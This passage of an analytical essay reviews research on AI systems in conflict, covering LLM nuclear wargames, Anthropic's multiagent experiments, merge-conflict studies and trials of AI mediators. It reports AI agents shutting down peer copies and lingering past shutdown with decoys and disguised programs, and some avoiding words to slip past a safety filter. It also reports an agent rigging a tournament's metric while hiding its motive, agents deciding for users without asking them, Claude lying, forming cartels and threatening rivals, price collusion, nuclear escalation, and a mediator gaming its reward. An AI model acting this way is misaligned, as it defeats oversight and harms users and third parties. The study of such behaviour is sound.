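The models' advice also changed with the name of the country. In Jensen and colleagues' otherwise identical scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. They may have been repeating what people write about North Korea or adjusting their advice to its actual position. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries could be strategically appropriate, but their design doesn't show which explanation is correct.

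Payne considers the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models to act out the Cold War. He answers that three models with the same briefing behaved very differently. This shows that the briefing didn't determine their choices, but it doesn't rule out imitation, because different models could draw on different parts of the literature on the Cold War. For instance, Gemini's remarks about the value of seeming unpredictable resemble a well-known idea from that period.

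The games' incentives explain much of the models' behavior. In Payne's game, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough territorial lead wins. A player who proposes a ceasefire while the other holds firm therefore loses territory. If both propose one, the game continues, because its rules don't include a negotiated settlement. It can end only through a territorial victory, a surrender, mutual destruction or the turn limit.

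The briefings in that game also discouraged concessions. In one, models read that they would lose their allies if they backed down, and in another, that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Under these conditions, it isn't very surprising that no model made a concession. GPT-5.2's long restraint in games without a deadline is more surprising, since the rewards alone can't explain it. Payne suspects that training on people's ratings had taught it to prefer restraint, but says he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

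GPT-5.2 took part in three of the studies, so its results allow a rough comparison:

| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | Reached this level in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a nuclear power with 12 to 20 turns to win | Reached this level in every game |
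| Touchent, English | Help Alpha win against a rival unable to retaliate | 100% of runs in all three situations |

These percentages measure different things, since a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game with many turns and only one when it answers a single question. But their order fits the incentives. The model used nuclear weapons most often when the rules guaranteed that a launch would win, and least often when it had nothing to win. On present evidence, incentives seem to best explain why nuclear use was common in some studies and rare in others. Imitation better explains why the same game led to different choices when only the language changed.

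### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Each study held constant something that another varied, and they used different games, so comparing them can't separate the effects of instructions, rules and wording. A better experiment would use one crisis and vary the three independently. The instructions would tell models either that they must win or that they must end the war. The more severe action would gain territory under one set of rules and nothing under another. The wording would describe either missiles and cities or coloured tokens, with the same numbers in both versions.

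If incentives drive escalation, models should escalate less when severe actions no longer bring an advantage, however the scenario is worded. If imitation drives it, calling the missiles "tokens" should change the models' choices even when the rules stay the same. Escalation could then rise or fall, because neutral words would remove the moral associations of nuclear war as well as the strategic ones.

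To test whether models use force to bring about peace, researchers would also need to vary what an overwhelming strike achieves. In some games it would end the war, and in others it would gain just as much territory but leave the war going. A model that uses force to end conflict should strike more often in the first kind of game, and the difference should be larger when it is told to end the war. The researchers would have to judge this from the model's actions, since its stated reasons are unreliable. They would also need many repetitions, because Jensen and colleagues often got different answers to the same question. Rivera and colleagues suggest pausing a simulation just before an escalation and rerunning that moment several times.

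The instruction to end the war would be the most informative part of the test because only it resembles the goal people give to mediators. A fair test would have to allow the game to end through a negotiated settlement, as well as through surrender or annihilation. All three would satisfy the instruction equally well. A model that surrendered on the first turn would have followed it exactly, with no use of nuclear weapons and hardly any deaths, but the government it was advising would still have good reason to be angry.

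## AI agents with incompatible tasks on one computer

Agents that share a computer can have a real conflict, because one agent can overwrite another's work or shut it down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an unplanned case. Anthropic had set copies of Mythos 5 to solve mathematics problems, but a fault sometimes started them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests to other services. Many shut down the copies they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for example by disguising their programs or launching decoys.

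These agents had compatible tasks and could probably all have finished by taking turns. Some mistakenly decided that a safety filter was shutting them down because of particular words in their reasoning, so they began to avoid those words. Anthropic calls this kind of event a "multiagent turf war" and found only one in the internal use of Mythos 5 that it monitored.

### Three copies of one model

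Two months later, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described an experiment that deliberately produced turf wars. Anthropic says behaviour in real use inspired the experiment, but doesn't say whether that behaviour was the mathematics incident. In each episode, three copies of one model ran on separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and a fourth machine held a Python program. One copy had to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. The researchers didn't tell the copies about one another. They ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each one for four hours.

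When an agent installed its own version of the program, it undid the work of the agent that had installed the previous one. That agent would find its work gone and restore it, undoing the other's work in turn. Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly stopped one another's programs and disguised harmful code as something routine or as another agent's work. An agent could get ahead this way without doing its own task any better, like the noughts and crosses program that crashed its opponents.

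One copy of Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, considered removing the other agents' access. In its reasoning, it described this as very aggressive and possibly harmful to "real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless struggle that would leave the program unusable. This is close to an argument for using force to make peace. As with the nuclear simulations, however, a model's stated reasons may not explain what it does.

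### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. The last column of this table adds what each outcome would mean for three users who each asked for a different language.

| Outcome | What counts | What the users get |
|---|---|---|
| Force | An agent ends the conflict by locking others out | At most one gets the language requested |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to continue | At most one gets the language requested |
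| Truce | All the agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way | Depends on the terms |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going after four hours | Nobody can rely on the program |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in all but two or three of its 120 episodes (98 per cent). Two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, mostly resorted to force or failed to settle, leaving dozens of episodes unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary, interprets Anthropic's chart as showing that Sonnet 5 reached the second-most truces, after Mythos 5.

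The 98 per cent truce rate includes episodes in which one copy of Mythos 5 locked the others out, later reversed the lockout and then agreed to a truce. The same happened with Mythos Preview. Since Anthropic classified these episodes by how they ended, the truce rate doesn't measure how much damage the agents did beforehand. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

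Even so, many of the truces were impressive. The agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They removed their harmful code, left written apologies, explained the problem and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

Anthropic suspects that the older models did worse because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. Training may also have contributed. In a LessWrong post also called *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a reader wondered whether the cooperation had emerged by itself or Anthropic had trained for it. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which Will Anderson wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, shows how much training can matter. In a simulated business competition, Claude lied, formed cartels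 and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic tested only its own models, and every group consisted of copies of one model, so the truce rate may not carry over to other developers' models or to groups of different models. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary, points out that Anthropic published the work as a blog post without a formal paper or code. It also notes that the researchers assigned the contradictory tasks themselves and gave the agents full control of the shared machine, two conditions that rarely occur together in normal use. The results show what can happen once such a conflict begins, but they can't be used to estimate how often one will begin.

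The agents were told to finish a rewrite, not to make peace, so agreeing to a truce might have required an agent to stop its assigned work. An agent told to end the conflict would have had a reason to seek a truce, but a lockout would also have satisfied that instruction, probably sooner.

### The tournament

In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 settled their conflict with a tournament. They agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and give the winner control of the code. In the example Anthropic describes, Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript politely conceded and gave up the tasks their users had assigned.

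The procedure had some features of a fair one. The agents agreed to it before they had the results, and it applied the same measurements to each version. Anyone with access to the three versions could also repeat the measurements. Kydd's disputants could not check a mediator's report this way, so they had to judge it by the mediator's motives.

But the Rust agent had expected to win when it proposed the tournament. In its reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept. It also reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". Rust programs are usually fast, so a performance test suited it. The choice of measure could well decide the winner, since a test of compile speed might have favoured Go, and a test of how easily web developers could maintain the code might have favoured TypeScript.

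Still, the other two agents were copies of the same model and presumably also knew that Rust is fast. Anthropic doesn't report that the Rust agent falsified any measurements. It tried to hide its motive, but the others could have guessed it, since each also had a language to promote. The Rust agent therefore manipulated the tournament, but fairly mildly. The agents could have removed most of its advantage by each nominating a measure and drawing lots to choose one.

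Even a neutral tournament would have left out the users. Drawing lots for the language would have treated all three agents equally, but two users would still have lost what they asked for without anyone consulting them. The agents themselves chose performance as a proxy for what the users wanted. A user might want TypeScript because her staff know no other language, and a faster program in Rust would then be useless to her.

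The agents couldn't have satisfied everyone, because the researchers had designed the three requests to conflict. But the tournament required a working version in each language, so the agents could have shown the users all three with the measurements and let them decide. Failing to consult the users seems worse than the choice of measure, and one can recognise this failure without knowing what any agent was thinking. *The Agents Called a Truce* reaches a similar conclusion and argues that agents shouldn't be able to decide among themselves whether they have done what a user wanted.

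Anthropic's definition of a truce covers both a tournament like this one and a request for a human to step in. Anthropic doesn't report how many truces were of each kind, so the 98 per cent figure can't show how often the users would still have had a say in the outcome. A developer who trained models to raise the truce rate would reward both kinds equally, and might end up with more tournaments, since they don't require waiting for a person to reply.

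### What agents leave out when they agree

More discussion among the agents might not have protected the users either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while individual agents held facts that should have changed the decision. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

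When agents disagree about a shared program, each may be the only one that knows why its user wants a particular programming language. If an agent doesn't mention the reason, or drops it once the others seem to agree, the group can reach a unanimous decision that ignores the most important fact.

Agents can also avoid conflict with one another at the expense of outsiders. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one argued that a price war would hurt them all. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. There was little hostility between the sellers, but their customers were worse off. Unlike the losers of the tournament, the sellers were at least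 following their instructions.

Anderson sees a tension between two aims: he wants agents to keep to their user's task instead of abandoning it for a group's, but he doesn't want them to pursue it so eagerly that they turn to extreme measures. He notes that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under another agent's direction helped make them defer to one another in the Hugging Face attack. Depending on its training, an agent in the turf war might have kept fighting because it had learned never to give way, or might have conceded to whichever agent first proposed a tournament because it had learned to defer.

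### Fewer clashes through less shared work

Anthropic also tested groups that had a common goal. It asked between 10 and 80 agents, all copies of one model, to spend 12 hours building a browser-based text fantasy game. The agents had a discussion forum and a shared code repository. They proposed changes to the game through pull requests, which others could merge into the main version or leave out.

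With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were ever closed. The requests often conflicted, and the agents abandoned the ones that did. For both models, the share of requests merged fell steeply as the groups grew. This isn't surprising, since the number of pairs of agents that might clash rises from 45 with 10 agents to 3,160 with 80.

Identical agents may also clash more than people would, because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another experiment, agents had to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

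Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of the pull requests they opened in the game experiment. But the typical agent achieved this by working almost entirely on its own files. Anthropic measured this with a score for code sharing. If an agent wrote a fraction w of a file, the file's sharing value for that agent is 1 − w, the fraction that others wrote. The agent's score is the average over its files, with each file weighted by w:

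S = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w.

For example, an agent that wrote half of each of two files has a sharing score of 0.5. An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores 0.09/1.1, or about 0.08. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, this definition means that tiny edits to other agents' files don't make an agent look collaborative. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 had both a relatively high sharing score and a high rate of merging.

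The agents that kept to their own files would look successful if measured by the number of clashes or the share of requests merged, because changes to different files don't produce a recorded merge conflict. They reduced clashes by working separately, as the office agent could by keeping the two employees apart.

Separation is often sensible in software because it lets people work on different parts of a large program without getting in one another's way. Separation becomes a problem when the parts depend on one another. In a game, one agent might write the system for fighting monsters and another the system for carrying weapons, with no conflict recorded, but the player might then be unable to fight with the weapons.

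The experiment can't show how much harm the separation did, because all the games were bad. They ran too fast or too slowly for human players, their interfaces were incomprehensible and they were very hard to learn. Changing how the agents were organised made little difference. Some groups received a list of teams to form, and others were told to follow the instructions of one agent named as chief executive. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that this executive had no real power, since it couldn't cancel work or control a budget.

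### Merge conflicts and discarded work

When agents work on the same code, somebody has to reconcile their changes. In another project at Anthropic, Claude agents working in parallel tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes. Agents can therefore destroy one another's work even when they aren't hostile and their aims are compatible.

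Research on such collisions includes *AgenticFlict* (2026), a large dataset of merge conflicts in pull requests that AI agents submitted on GitHub. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines pairs of pull requests that changed overlapping source code and were both merged. Of the 5,936 merges successfully replayed, 1,252 (21.1 per cent) produced a conflict in the text.

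They then examined 162 of the conflicts and compared 1,469 disputed passages with the text that the projects finally kept. These are the shares of passages that three simple rules would have reproduced exactly:

| Rule | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Keep the later pull request's text | 49.6% |
| Keep the earlier pull request's text | 28.4% |
| Keep both | 12.8% |
| At least one of the three | 76.2% |

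The first three figures add up to more than the fourth because different rules sometimes produce the same text. At least 63.4 per cent of the passages ended up identical to one side's version, even if none of them also matched the rule for keeping both. These figures don't show how much of the discarded text was valuable, because a later change may already include what the earlier one did or make it unnecessary.

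An agent that always kept the later text would remove every conflict marker without having to understand either change, but its result would match the text the project kept only about half the time. The paper therefore warns that removing the markers doesn't prove the changes have been meaningfully combined. The researchers hadn't completed a test of a language model on these conflicts, so the figures show what the projects kept, not what an AI agent would choose.

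Conventional merge tools can report fewer conflicts by discarding work. *LastMerge* (2025) describes a case in which one programmer deleted a variable's declaration while another edited it. The tool Spork made the deletion, discarded the edit and reported no conflict, whereas Mergiraf always reports a conflict in such cases. In 12.22 per cent of the merges compared, only one of the two tools reported a conflict. A team that chose its tool by the number of conflicts reported would favour Spork in the variable case, even though the edit was lost. Some of Mergiraf's reports are probably unnecessary, though, because a deletion and an edit cause trouble only when they affect the rest of the program.

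The wording of an instruction can also make discarding one side seem normal. *GitGoodBench* (2025), a test of how well agents use version control, tells the agent to help a junior colleague by resolving all the conflicts in a merge. It asks the agent to consider the surrounding code and the colleague's intent, but also to change "the side that you are accepting" as little as possible. That phrase implies that the agent will accept one side, as human developers often do, so an agent that followed the instruction closely might overlook a way to keep the intended effect of both.

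*CooperBench* (2026) takes more care to preserve both sides' work. To test whether coding agents can cooperate, it merges the features they wrote and runs tests on the result. It first tries an ordinary merge, then one that keeps both sides' lines. If neither passes the tests, it uses a small language model trained to remove the conflict markers while preserving the intent of both changes. It uses a small model instead of a larger commercial one so that the model will clean up the merge without fixing the agents' other mistakes.

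If the tests cover both features, a merge that drops either one will fail. The Mythos 5 tournament measured performance instead, so it could produce a winner without a check on whether each user got the language they asked for.

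## Trials of AI mediators and facilitators

Developers ask AI mediators and facilitators to bring about agreement, which nobody asked of the agents in the turf war, and then score the result. Their studies therefore come closest to testing what a system does when told to resolve a conflict. Some studies ask people which statement they would endorse, some compare the figures that group members write down, and others have a language model judge how far simulated disputants have moved. Any of these scores can rise because one party gave way or the talks ended early, so interpreting them depends heavily on what else the researchers measured.

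### A statement the group will endorse

In 2024 Google DeepMind published in *Science* a trial of the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The system drafts a statement of a group's common ground on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It uses two language models, according to the news report *AI could help people find common ground during deliberations*. Each member of the group writes an opinion. One model drafts possible group statements from these opinions, and the other predicts how strongly each member would agree with each draft.

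Those predictions rank the drafts for each member. The system combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts two at a time. Members then criticise the winning draft, the system writes new drafts in response, and the members rank the final statements themselves.

A voting rule of this kind can favour a majority. Suppose three members of a group of five rank a statement of their own view first, a compromise second and the opposing view last, while the other two have the reverse order. The majority's statement wins against each of the others by three votes to two, although all five might have been content with the compromise. Rankings don't record how much the two dislike the winner. The round of criticism gives the minority a chance to object, and the researchers report in *Science* that successful statements incorporated dissenting views while respecting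 the majority's position. However, the method doesn't guarantee that a minority will influence the wording.

The trial had 5,734 participants, including a representative sample of the UK population recruited by the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organises citizens' assemblies. In one part, a randomly chosen member of each six-person group also wrote statements on the group's behalf. Participants preferred the machine's statements to that member's 56 per cent of the time. The groups were less divided on the issues after the deliberation.

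Endorsement is an imperfect proxy for common ground because a writer can raise it by being vague. Almost anyone could endorse a statement that changes to the voting age deserve careful thought. However, outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human ones, which is some evidence that the machine did not win endorsement through vagueness.

Joongi Shin, who studies generative AI at Aalto University, thought such systems could cause ethical problems unless people can see the information that went into a summary. In the comparison with human mediators, the consent form mentioned algorithms, but Google DeepMind did not explicitly tell participants that an AI would write some of the statements. Michael Henry Tessler, one of the researchers, said the system was trained to find overlap, not to persuade. He acknowledged that it can't moderate a discussion,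 keep it on topic or check facts. A group that shares a false belief could therefore receive a well-written statement of it.

The human mediators in this trial were novices, so the 56 per cent figure is weak evidence about how AI compares with experienced ones. *Robots in the Middle*, a 2024 study by Jinzhe Tan and colleagues, also found favourable results for AI in a comparison with non-experts. The researchers wrote 50 dispute scenarios, then asked language models and human annotators to choose a type of intervention and write a message to the disputants. Judges who didn't know which responses were the model's rated its choice of intervention as equal to or better than the human's in 62 per cent of cases, and its message as equal or better in 84 per cent.

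These results are encouraging for a system that helps a person draft a message, but they don't show whether the messages would have settled a dispute, since no disputant had to answer them. Parisi and colleagues make a similar point about earlier comparisons, which were mostly based on isolated messages or tightly controlled exchanges. In their own charity trials, they followed live discussions through to a decision.

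### Dividing money among charities

Parisi and colleagues ran two trials in November 2025 and published them in June 2026. Across both trials, 846 people filled 879 places, because a few took part twice. Each group of three completed three rounds, dividing money among a different set of charities each time.

The first trial, with 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three had the same one-sentence instruction to move the group towards consensus. Every round had a facilitator, so this trial can't show whether facilitation helped.

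In the second trial, each of 225 groups had one round without a facilitator and one with each of two facilitators, both run by Gemini. The researchers told one facilitator to summarise people's views, point out tensions neutrally and suggest next steps. They gave the other a list of six common problems in discussions, such as one person dominating or the group getting stuck between two options, with a way to respond to each. They told both to be neutral and not to introduce their own ideas.

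| Result in the second trial | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in agreement score, out of 100 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| "I felt heard and understood", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Turns taken by participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality of turns (variance within a group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Change in share given to Global Fund for Women | (baseline) | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

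Neither facilitator significantly improved the rise in agreement, which was the main planned comparison. The researchers wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, which requires 264 groups by their formula. After dropouts they had 225, enough to detect an effect of about 0.21 at the same odds. The trial could therefore have missed a very small benefit, but probably not a large one.

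There was also little room for improvement. Groups without a facilitator began with an average score of about 89 and ended at about 96. The median score after discussion was 100, so at least half the groups ended in complete or almost complete agreement. Facilitators might do more in disputes where people have conflicting interests or hold different information.

The problem-spotting facilitator also had a reason to slow some groups down, because one of the six problems it looked for was agreement that came too quickly or without reasons. It recorded this problem 636 times, more than any other, and usually responded by checking whether people really agreed. A careful human facilitator might do the same, but checking can't raise a score that already counts the agreement as complete.

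In another planned comparison, participants preferred rounds with a facilitator, even though it didn't bring them closer together. In the first trial they liked Gemini and GPT-5 mini more than Claude Haiku, which typically spoke twice per discussion, while the others spoke five or six times. Yet agreement rose by 8.1 points with Haiku and 5.8 with GPT-5 mini. That difference wasn't significant, but it gives no reason to use people's preferences as a measure of agreement.

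The researchers hadn't designed the trial to test for a change in where the money went, so they call this finding exploratory, and another trial should check it. Three charities shared each round's budget, so a loss of 5.5 percentage points is about a sixth of an equal share (about 33 per cent). With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 chances to find a shift. But the p-values for Global Fund for Women were below 0.001, and if the facilitators had no effect, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that any of the 18 p-values would be that low.

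Based on the transcripts, the researchers suggest that the facilitators caused these shifts by repeating people's proposals. When a facilitator restates one person's unusual split, it may start to look like a serious option that the others should respond to. The facilitators had followed the instruction not to propose figures, but choosing which figures to repeat also influences the group. The shifts were a side effect that the facilitators' objective neither rewarded nor penalised, and they affected real donations without raising the agreement score.

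The evidence that people felt more included with a facilitator is also mixed. Many participants who preferred a facilitator wrote that it made sure everyone was heard (90 comments about the summarising facilitator and 106 about the problem-spotting one), while those who preferred no facilitator didn't mention inclusion. But when everyone rated how far they had felt heard, the scores were slightly lower with a facilitator. Participants also spoke slightly less, and their turns were about as unequal as before. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", though it applies to the people who liked the facilitator rather than to participants as a whole.

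### Simulated disputants who give in

Real mediation is usually confidential, so some researchers have language models play both the disputants and the mediator. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) present one such system, AgentMediation, in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*. They based it on 330 civil disputes from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court and produced more than 14,000 simulated mediations. The mediator hears each side, receives the established facts and proposes a solution, which the parties discuss for up to five rounds.

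At the end, each disputant chooses to accept the solution, reject it or remain uncertain. The mediation succeeds only if everyone accepts. The researchers also score the parties' satisfaction, how far they agree on the main issues and how likely they are to go to court. They varied the disputants' behaviour by telling them, for example, to compete or to put the other side's interests first. These are the results when all the disputants in a case had the same instruction:

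| Instruction to disputants | Success rate | Consensus | Satisfaction | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 71.0 | 54.8 | 24.0 |
| Collaborate | 99% | 76.3 | 61.1 | 19.0 |
| Accommodate the other side | 97% | 75.5 | 53.4 | 16.8 |
| Compete | 11% | 33.0 | 35.0 | 64.0 |

Chen and colleagues describe the result for accommodating disputants as "surface-level consensus", because consensus was high and satisfaction relatively low. The gap between those two scores isn't very informative by itself, because they measure different things and consensus was already 16 points higher when the disputants had no instruction. A more useful comparison is with collaborating disputants, who also nearly always reached agreement but were about 8 points more satisfied.

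The disputants gave in because the researchers had told them to, not because of the mediator. But the result shows which scores would miss a mediator that pressed people into giving in. Success and consensus would both look excellent, and litigation risk would look even better, since it was lowest among the accommodating disputants. People who put the other side first are unlikely to sue, whether or not the settlement is good for them.

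Satisfaction would be the only warning sign, and it is the hardest of these scores to judge. The language model judging the results agreed with legal experts at 0.67 on litigation risk but only 0.36 on satisfaction, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts agreed with one another no better on satisfaction, at 0.34.

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI mediators in disputes between people from different cultures. In one of its 1,661 simulated dialogues, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore argue about what makes a good neighbour, and the mediator points out that both want a pleasant place to live. The benchmark scores how far the mediator moves one speaker along a six-stage scale of attitudes to cultural difference, which runs from denial and defence, through acceptance, to integration. It does not measure whether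 the speakers settle their disagreement.

The main score, trajectory AUC, averages the speaker's progress over the rest of the conversation. If a speaker moves from defence to acceptance immediately and stays there, the score approaches 2, because acceptance is two stages above defence. If the speaker reaches acceptance only at the end, the score is much lower. A second score uses the judge's probabilities for all six stages, so it can reflect smaller movements.

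A mediator could raise both scores by making the speaker want the argument to stop. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that words of acceptance may reflect a wish to save face or avoid conflict. Human raters showed good agreement with the scores, but they were judging the same words. Researchers could question a real person privately or observe them over the following weeks, but a simulated speaker does not exist outside the conversation. Lee and colleagues also warn against using the method to suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it ethnocentric.

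### Scores that reward talking

In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) ran each simulated dispute with and without a mediator, so that the mediator wouldn't get credit for a dispute that would have ended without help. They drew 40 scenarios from real public disputes, keeping only those in which the parties reached no agreement in any of three unmediated trial runs. They then varied features such as the parties' emotional reactivity and culture, and tested eight models as mediators in 4,800 conversations.

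Each dispute has several topics, and each topic has a fixed set of options. A language model rates the parties' agreement on each topic, and the average becomes a consensus score S between 0 and 1. The mediator's consensus gain is

100 × (S with mediator − S without) / (1 − S without).

If the parties would have reached 0.50 unaided and reach 0.67 with the mediator, the gain is 34. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged about that much, and the average for all eight models was 26. Qwen3-30B averaged −7.9 in commercial disputes, so its parties ended up further apart than they would have without it.

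Earlier systems asked the judge to score every topic after every remark, which produced errors on topics the remark didn't address. SoCRATES updates a topic's score only when someone discusses it. Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, compared with 0.37 for an earlier method. The raters were two graduate students, supervised by a researcher with academic training in negotiation.

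The fixed options make it harder for a mediator to gain credit with a vague statement that each side interprets differently. But a mediator could still raise the consensus score without settling the dispute, because the score counts all topics equally, even though the researchers give each party weights for how much it cares about each one. In a dispute with four topics, a mediator who settled three minor ones and left the parties completely opposed on the one they cared about would score 0.75.

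A topic also keeps its last score when nobody mentions it again, so a mediator that obtained a hasty agreement could protect the score by changing the subject. The human raters followed the same rule, so their agreement with the judge doesn't rule this out. Yun and colleagues leave fairness, trust and the parties' satisfaction to future work, and a settlement that one side was pressured into would score the same as any other.

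The formula may also exaggerate small losses when the parties would nearly have agreed anyway. For example, if they would have scored 0.90 without a mediator but score 0.85 with one, the gain is −50. This may partly explain why every mediator's gain fell when the researchers made the disputants accommodating, in one case by 66.8 points.

Another SoCRATES measure, timeliness, would be much easier to exploit. It gives a mediator up to 100 points for speaking soon after agreement drops, whatever the mediator says. A mediator that interrupted after every remark would score close to 100. Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B had the highest scores, 84.6 each, and spoke after nearly a third of the parties' turns. They also had the two lowest average consensus gains. Nothing suggests that either model was trying to raise its timeliness score, and Yun and colleagues report timeliness alongside consensus gain,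 so the high scores don't mislead them.

CC-Mediation rewarded poorly timed remarks for a different reason. Its simulated speakers talk normally until the program prompts them to start a conflict. If the mediator speaks before then, the conversation continues but the program never sends that prompt. With no quarrel, the speakers' attitudes tend to improve, and the mediator gets credit for the improvement.

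Gemma-2-9B scored an average of 0.99 when it spoke at the wrong time and 0.66 when it spoke at the right time. Further training on the benchmark's dialogues raised its rate of correct timing from 22 to 97 per cent, but its overall score fell from 0.91 to 0.82. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have kept the worse model. Lee and colleagues noticed this and also compared scores for the correctly timed cases alone, where training raised the average from 0.66 to 0.81.

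The models couldn't have known that an early remark would cancel the conflict, so this was a flaw in the test and not a strategy. A system trained to maximise the overall score could still learn to speak early, just as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass his test without understanding it.

### Closing the case before the claims are met

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies to report that mediators exploited their measure of success. The researchers used language models to turn 972 Chinese cases from published books into dialogues, each with a mediator and on average three or four other participants. The cases include quarrels between neighbours, unpaid wages and family disputes. The researchers trained a mediator, ProMediAgent, to imitate the dialogues, then trained it further in simulated disputes, where another language model rewarded it according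 to how close it judged the mediation to be to completion.

The researchers describe what they call "Short-cut Resolution", in which a mediator gets superficial agreement without addressing everyone's claims. They say that models exploit the reward model to end the conversation early, often because language models misjudge what the parties have said. In their example, ProMediAgent handles a dispute in two different conversations. The shorter one resolves the dispute less thoroughly and leaves some claims unaddressed, but it scores better on the number of turns, the usual measure of efficiency.

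They address this with a score called mean attribute difference, or MAD. A language model places each party in one of four stages of willingness to change, adapted from a psychological theory of behaviour change. MAD is the average number of stages the parties move between the start and end of the conversation. In the example, the hurried conversation had a lower MAD.

The effect of the reward training is informative. These figures compare ProMediAgent before and after that training with the untrained model that had the highest MAD:

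| Mediator | Cases resolved | Average turns | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMediAgent before reward training | 76.9% | 11.6 | 0.97 |
| ProMediAgent after reward training | 90.7% | 10.3 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with prompts based on AI feedback | 76.7% | 12.1 | 1.09 |

After reward training, ProMediAgent was much better at closing cases but changed the parties' attitudes hardly any more than before. The other model closed fewer cases but changed attitudes more. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward, which contained no explicit signal about attitudes.

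One would expect this pattern if training had taught the mediator to take shortcuts, but it could also have an innocent explanation. The mediator might already have been moving the parties about as far as they would go, and training might have taught it to turn their willingness into an agreement.

Eight experienced human mediators judged whether a sample of cases had really been resolved, and MAD correlated with their judgements at 0.74. This supports MAD as a measure, but the sample came from Qwen2.5-14B. The human mediators didn't check cases from ProMediAgent, which was trained on the reward and where gaming would be most likely.

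MAD measures whether parties sound willing to change, but someone can become willing without getting what they are owed. One of the benchmark's 11 approved strategies is "strategic ambiguity", such as telling a young couple not to dwell on who is right. That may be good advice after a minor quarrel, but if one of them had a serious complaint, the mediator could raise MAD by persuading that person to drop it. MAD is better suited to checking a mediator trained on a different reward than to being the reward itself.

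### Did any mediator game its goal?

If their description is right, Wei and colleagues' example fits the usual definition of specification gaming, which doesn't require intent. The mediator met the measure of success while leaving part of the dispute unresolved. But a single example in a simulation is weak evidence, and they don't report how often this happened. The claim that ProMediAgent exploited its reward would be stronger if a count had shown that a larger proportion of its closed cases had unmet claims after reward training than before. The training would then be the likely cause.

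None of the other studies shows a mediator gaming its goal. In the charity trials, agreement, people's preferences and the allocation of money changed independently of one another, but the facilitators didn't raise the score they had been asked to improve. The dissatisfaction in AgentMediation came from instructions given to the disputants. The inflated scores in CC-Mediation came from the way the program continued the dialogue.

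These mediators also had few ways to cheat, because they could talk but couldn't remove a party, stop someone from complaining or edit the record. Their easiest shortcut was deception, which a mediator whose only goal is peace has reason to use. The agreement scores don't measure whether what the mediator told the parties was true. A mediator that falsely told each side that the other was about to walk out could have scored as well as an honest one in any of the simulations.

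## What dispute services in use count as resolved

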